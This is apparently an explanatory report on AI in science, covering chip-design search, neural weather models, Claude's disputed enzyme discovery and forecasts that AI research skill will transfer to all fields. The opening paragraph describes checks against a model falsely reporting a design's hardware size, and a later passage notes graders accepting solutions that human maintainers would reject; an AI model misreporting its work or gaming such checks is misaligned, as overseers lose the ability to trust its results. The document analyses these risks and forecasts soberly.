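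ArchAgent v2 had a similar problem with storage limits. ChampSim can't measure how much storage a prefetcher would need in hardware, so the team required each candidate to include a function that reports its size, and rejected any that exceeded the limit. The language model wrote both the design and this function. The team used capital letters in the prompt to warn the model against false reporting, other language models checked samples of the code, and a person checked the final design.

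Exact mathematics is much safer for automated search, because a program can confirm that a multiplication method is always correct. Most engineering goals are harder to define. Igor Markov, the chip-design researcher who criticised AlphaChip, told Tom's Hardware that anyone who asks a model for the best AI chip without formally defining "best" will be playing "whack-a-mole" with the results.

Defining the problem well can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. In a field without an established simulator or an agreed measure of success, researchers would have to do that work before starting the search.

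## Neural networks in scientific modelling

Program search depends on simulators, which are often slow. In several sciences, researchers now train neural networks to replace simulators. Weather forecasting is a well-developed example. It is also unusually well suited to studying transfer, because researchers can remove one kind of event from the historical data, retrain the network and test whether it can still predict such events.

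### How a network forecasts the weather

A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and gives each cell a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. It uses equations from physics to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. It approximates clouds and other features smaller than a cell.

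A network starts from the same kind of grid and predicts the whole grid several hours ahead, often six, in a single calculation, without solving the equations. Its training data usually includes ERA5, a *reanalysis* that reconstructs decades of past weather by fitting a physics-based model to observations. The network receives the weather at one moment and predicts what came next, and training adjusts it to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, a program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps.

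Errors build up along the way, because each step starts from a slightly wrong grid and adds a mistake of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step adds 0.05 degrees of temperature error and makes the existing error 5 per cent larger. If $e_n$ is the error after $n$ steps, then

$$e_{n+1} = 1.05\,e_n + 0.05$$

The error is about 0.2 degrees after one day, 1.7 after five days and 6 after ten. Without the 5 per cent growth, it would be 2 degrees after ten days. Real errors level off once the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season. Conventional forecasts also get worse with time, because small differences in the atmosphere tend to grow. But a network can also drift into states unlike anything in its training data, and its predictions may then stop making physical sense.

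A neural network weather model is faster than a conventional one mainly because each calculation advances the forecast by hours instead of minutes. Most of its arithmetic is also matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very quickly. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed-up over leading conventional models at 10,000 to 100,000 times once the network is trained.

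Most weather networks still depend on conventional systems. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most get their starting grid from *data assimilation*, in which a physics-based system combines recent observations with an earlier forecast. Some researchers are trying to use networks for this step too. *FlowDA* (2026) describes adapting a weather network called Aurora for data assimilation.

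### From weather to pollution and waves

Protein structure prediction was an earlier success for neural networks in science. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and its designers built a good deal of biology into it. For example, it compares the protein with related ones from other species, because two positions that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. That design would not help with predicting rain. The general method transferred to biology, but only after researchers had adapted it heavily to proteins.

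*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma et al., 2024) describes Aurora, a 1.3-billion-parameter Microsoft model designed so that its skill would be easier to reuse. Its developers pretrained it on more than a million hours of data, mostly about the atmosphere, then fine-tuned it for several kinds of forecast using much less data.

Air quality was probably the hardest of these. The European service CAMS simulates chemical reactions as well as weather, so its forecasts take about ten times as much computing as weather forecasts alone. Bodnar and colleagues had less than five years of its current analyses to fine-tune Aurora, plus older data of lower quality. On six months of later data, Aurora matched or beat CAMS on 74 per cent of the quantities tested. CAMS was better at ozone in the very high atmosphere and at twelve-hour forecasts of pollutants in the lower atmosphere.

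The team also compared the fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch on the air-quality data. Pretraining improved the forecasts of every quantity, by an average of 54 per cent. This is direct evidence of skill transfer, and it is plausible because wind carries pollution, so learning to predict wind should help a model predict pollution. But *FlowDA* lists a reanalysis of atmospheric chemistry among Aurora's pretraining data, while Bodnar and colleagues describe using it in fine-tuning. If pretraining included some of it, the gain didn't come from weather data alone.

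Using data that went back only to 2016, Aurora predicted ocean-wave quantities such as height and direction, and matched or beat the conventional wave model on 86 per cent of them. For tropical cyclones, the team fine-tuned Aurora on weather data and tracked each storm by finding the lowest pressure. In the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, its predicted tracks were 6 per cent more accurate than the official forecasts one day ahead, and 20 to 25 per cent more accurate two to five days ahead. These results show that Aurora is useful, but comparing it with existing services can't show how much the pretraining contributed.

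Air, waves and pollution are closely connected, so Aurora is a fairly limited test of transfer. Walrus, from the research group Polymathic AI, is a more ambitious attempt, trained on many kinds of simulation of fluids and other physical systems. Comparing Walrus with a model trained from scratch on a new kind of simulation would show whether its broader training helps there. Aurora's developers made this kind of comparison for air quality.

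### Removing the strongest storms

None of the teams that tested transfer in language models removed a subject from pretraining, but Sun and colleagues did the equivalent with the weather model FourCastNet. They trained 25 copies, five on each of five versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, and tested them on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

They measured a cyclone's strength by the pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. To remove the strong cyclones, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. Category 5 storms fall below 970 hPa in this data.

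| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, with no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Much too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | In that ocean, better than with none in training but worse than with all |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | In that ocean, better than with none in training but worse than with all |

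One example is Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds sped up by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day. The copies trained on strong cyclones predicted this rapid growth about a day late, and nearly all of their forecasts reached Category 5. The copies trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa throughout the five-day forecast. Someone relying on them would have expected a moderate storm, with no sign that the forecast was unreliable.

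These copies were still about as good at predicting everyday weather, weak cyclones and the tracks of strong ones. This makes sense because a cyclone's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which aren't rare. A model can therefore score just as well on the usual averages but fail at the most dangerous part of a forecast.

Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help either, although the training data contained plenty with pressures below 988 hPa. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the storms work. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from rising air and condensing water vapour, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, and their strong winds coincide with low pressure much less reliably.

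Training on strong cyclones in other oceans did help. When the team removed strong cyclones from the training data only for the western Pacific, the model could still predict that the test storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 storms it did about as well as the model trained on the full data. The researchers hadn't expected this, because the inputs implicitly identify the region, and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

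The model could apply what it had learned to a new place if the training data included the same kind of storm, at similar strength, elsewhere. Similar physics alone wasn't enough, since weak and strong tropical cyclones work in much the same way and the model still couldn't extrapolate from one to the other. Even with all the data, it hadn't fully learned the underlying physics, and its forecasts broke a basic balance between wind and pressure within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre.

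The experiment covers only one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other networks trained in similar ways to have the same weakness, but they lacked the resources to repeat the training on them. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), the team reached a similar conclusion about transfer between regions from the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was unprecedented there.

### Speed-ups against weak baselines

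Claims that networks are thousands of times faster than conventional methods deserve some suspicion. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations. Of the 76 claiming to beat a standard method, 60 had compared the network with a weak baseline.

One common mistake was to compare a fairly inaccurate network with a very accurate solver, even though the solver could also run faster by giving up accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is 100 times faster than a solver on a 256 × 256 grid but only as accurate as the same solver on a 64 × 64 grid. The coarser grid has one-sixteenth as many cells and can usually take steps four times as long, so the solver would run about 64 times faster on it. At equal accuracy, the network is then only about 1.6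 times faster than the solver.

Other papers used a slow solver when much faster ones existed. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the network in seven. Only four of the 82 papers in their review reported that a network did worse than a standard method. Researchers presumably get more failures than they publish.

The review describes work published by 2024. Researchers now routinely test neural weather models against a harder standard, the best forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose system many meteorologists consider the leading one. The networks are often more accurate as well as faster, so speeding up the ECMWF model with a coarser grid wouldn't make it match them. These results don't support the older claims about fluids, which need new comparisons.

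McGreivy and Hakim also object that speed comparisons leave out the computing used for training. Figures from Bodnar and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this for Aurora. Its pretraining took about two and a half weeks on 32 graphics processors, or roughly 13,000 processor-hours. A five-day air-quality forecast takes a little over two minutes on one processor, so the pretraining used as much computing as about 370,000 such forecasts. Bodnar and colleagues estimate that Aurora is 50,000 times faster than CAMS. If that ratio applies to total computing and not just waiting time, the pretraining used about as much computing as seven CAMS forecasts. The full amount is higher, because this leaves out fine-tuning, failed experiments and the physics-based simulations behind the training data. Still, a service that issues forecasts every day would probably save that much computing quickly.

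### Forecasting record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) reported a serious weakness in the networks. The study tested several models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on temperatures and winds that had broken local records. It included 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone, but it counted each grid cell and time separately, so one heatwave could produce many records.

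The networks mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, on ordinary weather, but HRES was better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The networks predicted too few records, and the more a day exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it. The researchers concluded that the networks can't extrapolate beyond their training data, which would fit the cyclone experiment. KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, lists possible remedies that include adding simulated extreme events to the training data and combining networks with physics-based models.

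Wessel and colleagues replied in October that the comparison was the problem. These networks were trained to minimise squared error, so each one predicts an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a city's record is 40 degrees, and Tuesday has a 70 per cent chance of reaching 36 degrees and a 30 per cent chance of reaching 42. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37.8 degrees, which is below the record even if the network has correctly learned that there is a 30 per cent chance of breaking it. HRES simulates one possible outcome instead of averaging, so it can forecast a record.

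It is fairer to compare *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent different possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues tested two networks that produce ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble at predicting whether a heat record would be broken, and WeatherGen was 21 per cent better. Depending on the forecast length, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

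Much of that gap came from a known flaw in the physics-based ensemble, whose forecasts are too similar to one another. Weather services often correct for this statistically, and a standard correction reduced the share of records the ensemble missed to between 9 and 16 per cent. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its overall score on them improved by only 14 per cent. The networks still had an advantage over this strong baseline.

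This is good evidence against the claim that physics-based models are always better at predicting record heat, but it doesn't settle whether the networks can extrapolate. The study covers one year and doesn't test cold or wind records. A local record also isn't necessarily outside the training data, because a temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Cairo. The networks may be drawing on examples from hotter places, as FourCastNet drew on strong cyclones from other regions. Sun and colleagues set a much harder test by removing strong cyclones worldwide from the training data.

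Newer neural networks predict a cyclone's path better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared ensembles on storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare, and it also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But FGN and another Google model, GenCast, tended to underestimate peak winds for the first several days of a forecast, and ECMWF's ensemble was closer. Good location forecasts are very useful for deciding whom to evacuate, though a weather service would still want a physics-based forecast of the cyclone's strength.

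### General language models in biology

Aurora and FourCastNet learned from physical data. The developers of general language models make the broader claim that a model which reads, reasons and programs well can also do science. Some of the evidence comes from protein design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude ran a design campaign for 15 target proteins with little human help beyond the initial prompt. More than 20 per cent of its designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from 90 per cent for some targets to zero for others. Most of the targets are common in benchmarks, so Claude's training data may have included published designs for them, but two were new and make a better test.

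Anthropic made a bigger claim on 23 September 2026, when *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had discovered a new family of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

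Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, and 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database. The agents picked out 3,500 enzymes, which Anthropic narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude found the pattern by reading the DNA sequence itself. Standard search programs look for features researchers specified in advance, so they can miss anything unexpected. Program search is also unsuited to the task, because no verifier can score whether an enzyme is interesting.

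Nobody has shown what the new system does. The work hasn't gone through peer review. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the preliminary results were very interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that the company suspected the system might be a new gene-editing mechanism.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of the New York Times' reporting, he says that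 he found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude later found. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude hadn't trained on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre and Anthropic could both be right, since he may have found the enzymes first without Claude ever using his work. In that case, Claude reached the same result as a specialist who had studied the subject for years, which would be impressive and would make the finding more credible. If his drafts were in the training data, Claude may have recognised the repeats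 partly because it had already encountered a description of them.

Even an independent discovery wouldn't show that skill at software or general reasoning had carried over to biology; Anthropic says its new life sciences group's work ranges from training Claude in biology to running experiments. Yoon and colleagues also traced Claude's behaviour to signals inside the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, but that doesn't show which training produced them. To settle the dispute with Mestre, Anthropic could let an outside auditor search the training data for his drafts.

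## The argument that skill at AI research will carry over to every field

Anthropic trains Claude in biology, and OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model in chip design. Some forecasters expect this field-by-field work to matter much less once AI can do AI research. They think a system far better than people at improving AI would soon be far better than people at developing drugs, practising law and every other kind of mental work.

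The first half of that prediction may come true soon. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in it. The second half depends on whether skill at AI research transfers to other fields.

### The step in AI 2027

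The best-known version of the argument appears in AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over the coding at a leading AI company in early 2027 and within about a year reaches *superintelligence*, meaning it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, divide that year into stages. AI first surpasses the best human coders, then matches the best AI researchers at much greater speed, then far surpasses them at AI research, and finally far surpasses people at everything. The last stage depends on transfer. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a fixed team of human researchers would need 95 years to complete it. But the AI at that point would advance AI software about 250 times as fast as people could, and would speed up further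 as it improved, so in their simulation the stage takes about two months. (Their 80 per cent range runs from about four days to more than a century.)

They treat the move from AI research to all cognitive tasks as a modest step, about half as big as the jump from matching the best AI researchers to far surpassing them. They justify this in a single sentence, predicting that many of the AI's research skills will transfer, especially if it trains in environments designed to teach general skills.

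In an online discussion, a reader objected that this step seemed under-argued for something so important. One of the forecast's authors agreed that the supplement hadn't justified it thoroughly, explained that the team hadn't got around to it, and gave the basic case. It can be set out as four premises:

1. An AI that fully automates AI research must be able to plan and act over long periods in many different situations.
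2. Those abilities are largely independent of subject, so they will carry over to other fields.
3. Automated research will produce models that learn from much less data.
4. Such models will quickly pick up whatever knowledge of a field they still lack.

The admission means that the two months rest on a guess, though the premises could still be true. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The group replaced the forecast in December 2025, but AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) still describes its translation from research ability to general ability as "very rough". Lifland has also become less confident of a fast transition. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he gives a median of two years from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, and about a one-in-five chance that it takes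 more than ten.

### Reed's reply

Tom Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) gives the most developed reply. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce expertise in other fields. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that practice requires real problems and some way to tell good answers from bad ones. For most jobs, he argues, AI companies don't have records that AI could practice on, and simulation can't supply them. He concludes that AI will become expert in most fields only by working in them, and only as fast as businesses adopt it.

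Reed argues that the records are missing because people write a great deal about work online but rarely record how they do it step by step. Programming is a major exception, because the code that programmers publish is the work itself. For most other jobs, he compares a language model to a chess program trained only on commentary, never on games. He also asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and suggests that AI is in that position now for most other jobs.

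Reed argues that simulation fails for two reasons. First, AI researchers in a data centre can't check whether a model has mastered a task they don't understand. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Second, in business, the missing information doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until they can buy it, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

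Reed warns that the essay contains "bombastic claims" and says his view of what data AI companies hold is partly a guess. He still thinks superintelligence will come, but later and through wide use.

### Planning over long periods

Lifland uses the term *long-horizon agency* for the abilities in the first two premises. They include breaking a problem into parts, noticing and correcting mistakes, telling whether the work is progressing, and switching approach when it isn't. An AI researcher needs all of them when a month-long training run starts to go wrong, and so does a manager introducing a new booking system in a hospital.

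Automating AI research may not require much skill at long-term planning or management. AlphaEvolve found faster kernels by making thousands of short attempts, each with a score, and never had to plan a month ahead. If the same method worked for most AI research, the system that automated it might have learned little about managing anything. Kokotajlo and Lifland would answer that their milestone requires an AI to do the whole job of the best human researcher, including *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. A system without those abilities would still need people to direct it.

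That answer makes the first premise much stronger, but it also makes the milestone harder to reach, and a quick route to superintelligence requires a milestone that is both near and broad. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a critique of the forecast, one reader suggested that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to compete with the best experts at basically everything except vision. If so, there would be little left to transfer, but AI might take a long time to get there. If the milestone is narrower, AI could reach it sooner, but it is less clear that its skills would be useful in a hospital.

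Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss a related objection from Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI, who think AI research needs such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate ordinary jobs first. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree about the range of abilities but still expect AI research to come first, because companies have a strong incentive to automate it, the data is easy to get, and the work is mental rather than physical. But if easy data is part of the reason AI masters AI research early, that success is weaker evidence about fields where data is hard to get.

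The second premise has some experimental support. Training agents to use tools seems to have made them better at software engineering, and worked solutions to a number game improved a model's answers to science questions. Persistence and error-checking carried over, but so did habits that were wrong for the new field. For example, the models in Verkor's chip project reasoned about circuit timing as programmers would and got it wrong.

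Kokotajlo and Lifland don't assume that transfer is automatic either. They gave only a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. That is low for people who expect broad transfer, because coding and AI research are very closely related. Their view is consistent, since they also allow for further training before AI masters every other field, but the low figure suggests that they may not allow for enough.

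Lifland suggests checking whether general agency is improving by measuring how steeply models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Models now do well on tasks that take a person a minute and fail more often on longer ones. If they are getting better at planning and recovering from errors in general, the longest tasks should benefit most, and the decline should become less steep. He says in the AXRP interview that this doesn't seem to be happening yet. Even if it did, METR's tasks are mostly software, so the result would show only that agency carries over from short software tasks to long ones, which leaves open whether it carries over to law.

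Research taste may transfer only in part. One of the forecast's authors, replying to the critique, called it the key skill and "relatively domain-general", while agreeing that expertise helps. Someone who has learned in AI research to run a cheap test before an expensive one will do the same in biology. But an experienced cell biologist also recognises when a result is too good to be true, because she has seen contaminated samples produce it. Such knowledge comes from particular experiments and goes out of date as a field moves on.

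### Learning from less data

A model's *data efficiency* is how much it improves from a given amount of experience. People can learn many new tasks from far fewer examples than language models need, so models have a lot of room to improve.

Supporters of the argument are unsure how soon that improvement will come. In the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo names data efficiency and *continual learning* (learning on the job instead of only in separate rounds of training) as two especially plausible limits of current AI. He thinks AI could plausibly match humans at both within a few years, but he wouldn't be very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small part of the distance. In 2025 he and Lifland guessed that human researchers would need 2 to 15 years to overcome a barrier of this kind. Their example of earlier progress was the move from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a later game-playing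 system that learns from much less play. Games are a favourable case, though, because a computer can supply as much practice as researchers want and score it exactly.

Reed doubts that better algorithms will be enough to make models capable in every field. He cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who say better data accounts for most of the gains in what models achieve with a given amount of computing. One reply is that preparing data is part of AI research, so automated researchers would get better at that too. This reply is weaker for fields without a verifier, such as contract law, where the automated researchers would need a lawyer to tell them which of their practice answers were good.

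Reed has a similar objection to the idea that automated researchers could perfect continual learning in a data centre and then let their models learn everything else once deployed. The researchers would need to test learning algorithms on a wide range of real problems to know which worked better. But they may be able to find such problems without leaving the data centre. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training AI researchers by giving a model only information from before a certain date and asking it to predict the most promising breakthroughs of the following six months. Researchers could do the same with old legal cases, engineering failures or clinical trials. Historical records can't show what would have happened if someone had made a different choice, but they would let researchers compare learning algorithms across many subjects.

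Reed's simplest objection to the fourth premise is that greater efficiency doesn't help where there is no data, even if a model can learn a hundred times as much from each example.

This is true, but a model rarely has to start from nothing. A graduate who joins a drug company usually has no record of the job to study, but she reads the manuals, watches her colleagues and becomes useful within months. A model with human-level data efficiency could presumably do the same, and many copies of it could learn at once. If 10,000 copies each did a day's work in a field and pooled what they had learned, they would gain 40 years of experience, at 250 working days a year. Much of that experience would be repetitive, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but they could still soon see more than any one person sees in a career.

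But the copies can only get that experience by working in the field, which is what Reed means by deployment. Kokotajlo also relies on experience from deployment when he suggests that learning from a whole fleet of agents might make up for poor data efficiency. The remaining disagreement is about order and speed. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in 2027 and the great expansion of robots and factories follows in 2028. Reed expects wide use in the economy to come first, because AI would gain the skills through that use.

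Running many copies of an AI also can't make a slow experiment finish sooner, and even short waits matter when the forecast speed is so high. Getting through 95 years of human research in two months requires an average speed-up of about 600 times. If just 1 per cent of that work still ran at human speed, the stage would take a little over a year, about seven times as long.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI can also make faster progress by choosing better experiments, without running them faster. The critic of their forecast answers that progress depends on many different activities, some of them specific to each field, and that better choices can't make up for every delay. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic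 admits misunderstanding what "superhuman AI researcher" meant. The critic still finds the very high speed-ups hard to accept, but allows that this may be a failure of intuition.

### Why developers buy training tasks field by field

AI developers pay for large numbers of reinforcement learning *environments*. Each one gives a model a task, the tools to attempt it and an automatic score. According to Reed, the start-up Mechanize says each of its environments is the work of one engineer, who spends a week fixing one failure observed in a leading model.

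Reed takes this as a sign that skills don't carry over well, since a developer would have little reason to teach its models office work one task at a time if the models could soon teach themselves. He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks the companies' behaviour hints that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

The purchases could also just be a cheap way to get useful skills sooner. If each environment takes an engineer a week to build, and that week costs $10,000, a thousand environments would cost $10 million, a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. The company would probably pay that much to sell its models to accountants now, even if it expected the models to learn accounting without help in two years.

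Training on many narrow tasks may also produce a general skill. Reed reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei answered Patel by comparing reinforcement learning to the era of GPT-2, an early language model that learned to handle many kinds of text because its pretraining covered so many. Reed considers this a weak analogy, though he notes that Mechanize seems to agree with Amodei. Kokotajlo, too, thinks AI might automate its own research after training on a far more diverse set of environments. People on both sides therefore expect developers to buy tasks in many fields, so those purchases can't show which side is right.

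Developers have said little about whether training a model in some fields makes later ones easier to teach. OpenAI confirms in its summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data that it creates data for fields where specialised material is scarce, which supports Reed's claim that some fields lack such material. But it doesn't say whether it saw this effect.

The number of training environments needed per field would be more informative. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 environments to bring a model up to a professional standard in accounting. If it then needs another 10,000 each for insurance and logistics, the model is learning each field separately. If it needs only 3,000 for insurance and 500 for logistics, earlier training is helping. This comparison works only if the fields are about equally hard and the developer also accounts for any new model's pretraining. Only AI companies have the records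 to make it.

Even a constant number wouldn't rule out a later change. A reader of Reed's essay points to *grokking*, in which a model that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly learns the rule behind them. General skill might appear just as suddenly once a model had trained on enough tasks. That is possible, but it would be hard to disprove because nobody knows how many tasks would be enough. The same reader suggests that AI companies could get the data they need by starting with industries where deployment is easy. Reed could largely accept this, since deployment would be quicker but still necessary.

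### A circuit, a drug and a company

Designing a circuit with a good simulator is the easiest of these tasks on either view. A model can practise entirely in simulation, trying a design, seeing what is wrong and trying again within minutes. Supporters of the transfer argument would expect an AI that excels at AI research to master circuit design quickly, and Reed would expect it to do so after enough practice. He might even treat circuit code like software, since writing the code is much of the work. Success therefore doesn't favour either view unless researchers know how much circuit training the model has had.

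An AI's skill at drug development is separate from how much it shortens the process. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, with three spent on analysis and design and nine on laboratory work and trials. An AI that did the analysis and design 100 times as fast would cut the total only to about nine years. This doesn't refute the transfer argument, because even the best drug developer in the world would have to wait for patients' results. The AI could also choose better drugs to test. If one candidate in ten now succeeds and the AI raised that to one in four, a company that tested 40 candidates would get ten drugs instead of four, though none would arrive much sooner.

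Reed doesn't expect a data centre full of geniuses to cure Alzheimer's disease. His view implies that the AI would keep choosing drug candidates poorly until it had seen many of its own fail, because companies keep private much of what they have learned from earlier failures. Supporters of the transfer argument would expect it to choose well after reading the published research and seeing a fairly small number of new results. Researchers could test this without waiting for a finished drug by asking the AI to predict the results of trials already under way and comparing its predictions with those of experts.

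Running a company is the hardest case for the transfer argument. An AI that had managed thousands of research agents would have practised setting priorities and checking other agents' work, which should help. But a company's results depend on how customers, staff and rivals respond to its decisions, and it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. Reed credits the writer Scott Alexander with the idea that AI developers will eventually have to replace tests with real tasks, so that the only informative way to test whether an AI can run a restaurant is to have it open and run one.

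Still, an AI wouldn't need to predict customers perfectly, since human managers can't either, and Kokotajlo and Lifland define superintelligence by comparison with the best of them. Some people run companies well after far less practice than a chess program gets, so general ability and a little experience are evidently enough for them. It is hard to say how many such people there are, because founders who fail get less attention. If good management depends mostly on general ability, an AI could do well after a few months, but if it depends mostly on knowledge of a particular market, the AI would need time in that market like anyone else.

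The two views therefore differ in what they predict for an AI that leads the world in AI research but is new to the field in question:

| Task | Result that would count against the transfer argument | Result that would count against Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a circuit | The AI needs as much circuit training as earlier, weaker models did | With manuals and a simulator but no circuit training, it matches specialists within days |
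| Developing a drug | It predicts trial results no better than earlier models, even after seeing some new results | It predicts them better than drug companies' own scientists, without access to their files |
| Running a company | After a year in charge of many small firms, it still does worse than ordinary managers | Its firms do better than those of experienced managers from the start |

Each test needs to be repeated many times, because one profitable firm or one correct prediction could be luck. The circuit test is the most practical, but success on it would count least against Reed's view, because he claims only that AI can't learn most things inside a data centre. Clear success at predicting trial results or running small firms would be much harder for him to explain. No AI yet fits the description in the table, but developers could run the same tests on successive models now. If models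 need less training in each new field as they get better at AI research, the transfer argument will look much stronger well before anyone fully automates AI research.

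## Whether better chip design speeds up AI development

Chip design, unlike law or medicine, produces hardware used to build AI. A model that designs better chips gives its developer more computing power, which can help train a better model, which can then design better chips. Whether this feedback loop would keep speeding up AI progress depends on how much each round adds and how long it takes. If OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a fair guide, one round takes about two years, and design is little more than a third of that.

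### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could help to improve AI. An *intelligence explosion* is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI's own work. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design done at companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the work of producing more chips, from mining raw materials to building and running factories.

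They measure the room for improvement in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with software efficiency. An algorithm that trains the same model with half the calculation doubles effective compute, just as doubling the number of chips would.

| Loop | Delay before an improvement pays off | Room to increase effective compute | Chance that the loop would accelerate by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
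| Software | About three months to train a new model, less to improve a finished one | About a trillion times | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips | About a million times | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth | About 80% |

The estimated chance is about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together and about 90 per cent for all three loops, assuming that AI has already automated all the work in each loop and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

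Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the limits are rougher than they look. The figure for software starts from a guess that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10²⁹ calculations to train, about 100,000 times as many as a person needs to learn. It then multiplies that ratio by ten million to allow for improvement beyond the human brain. The figure for chip technology assumes that chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for ordinary computation. The estimated room for improvement with the current kind of chip is about a hundredfold, which is probably the more useful number for the next decade.

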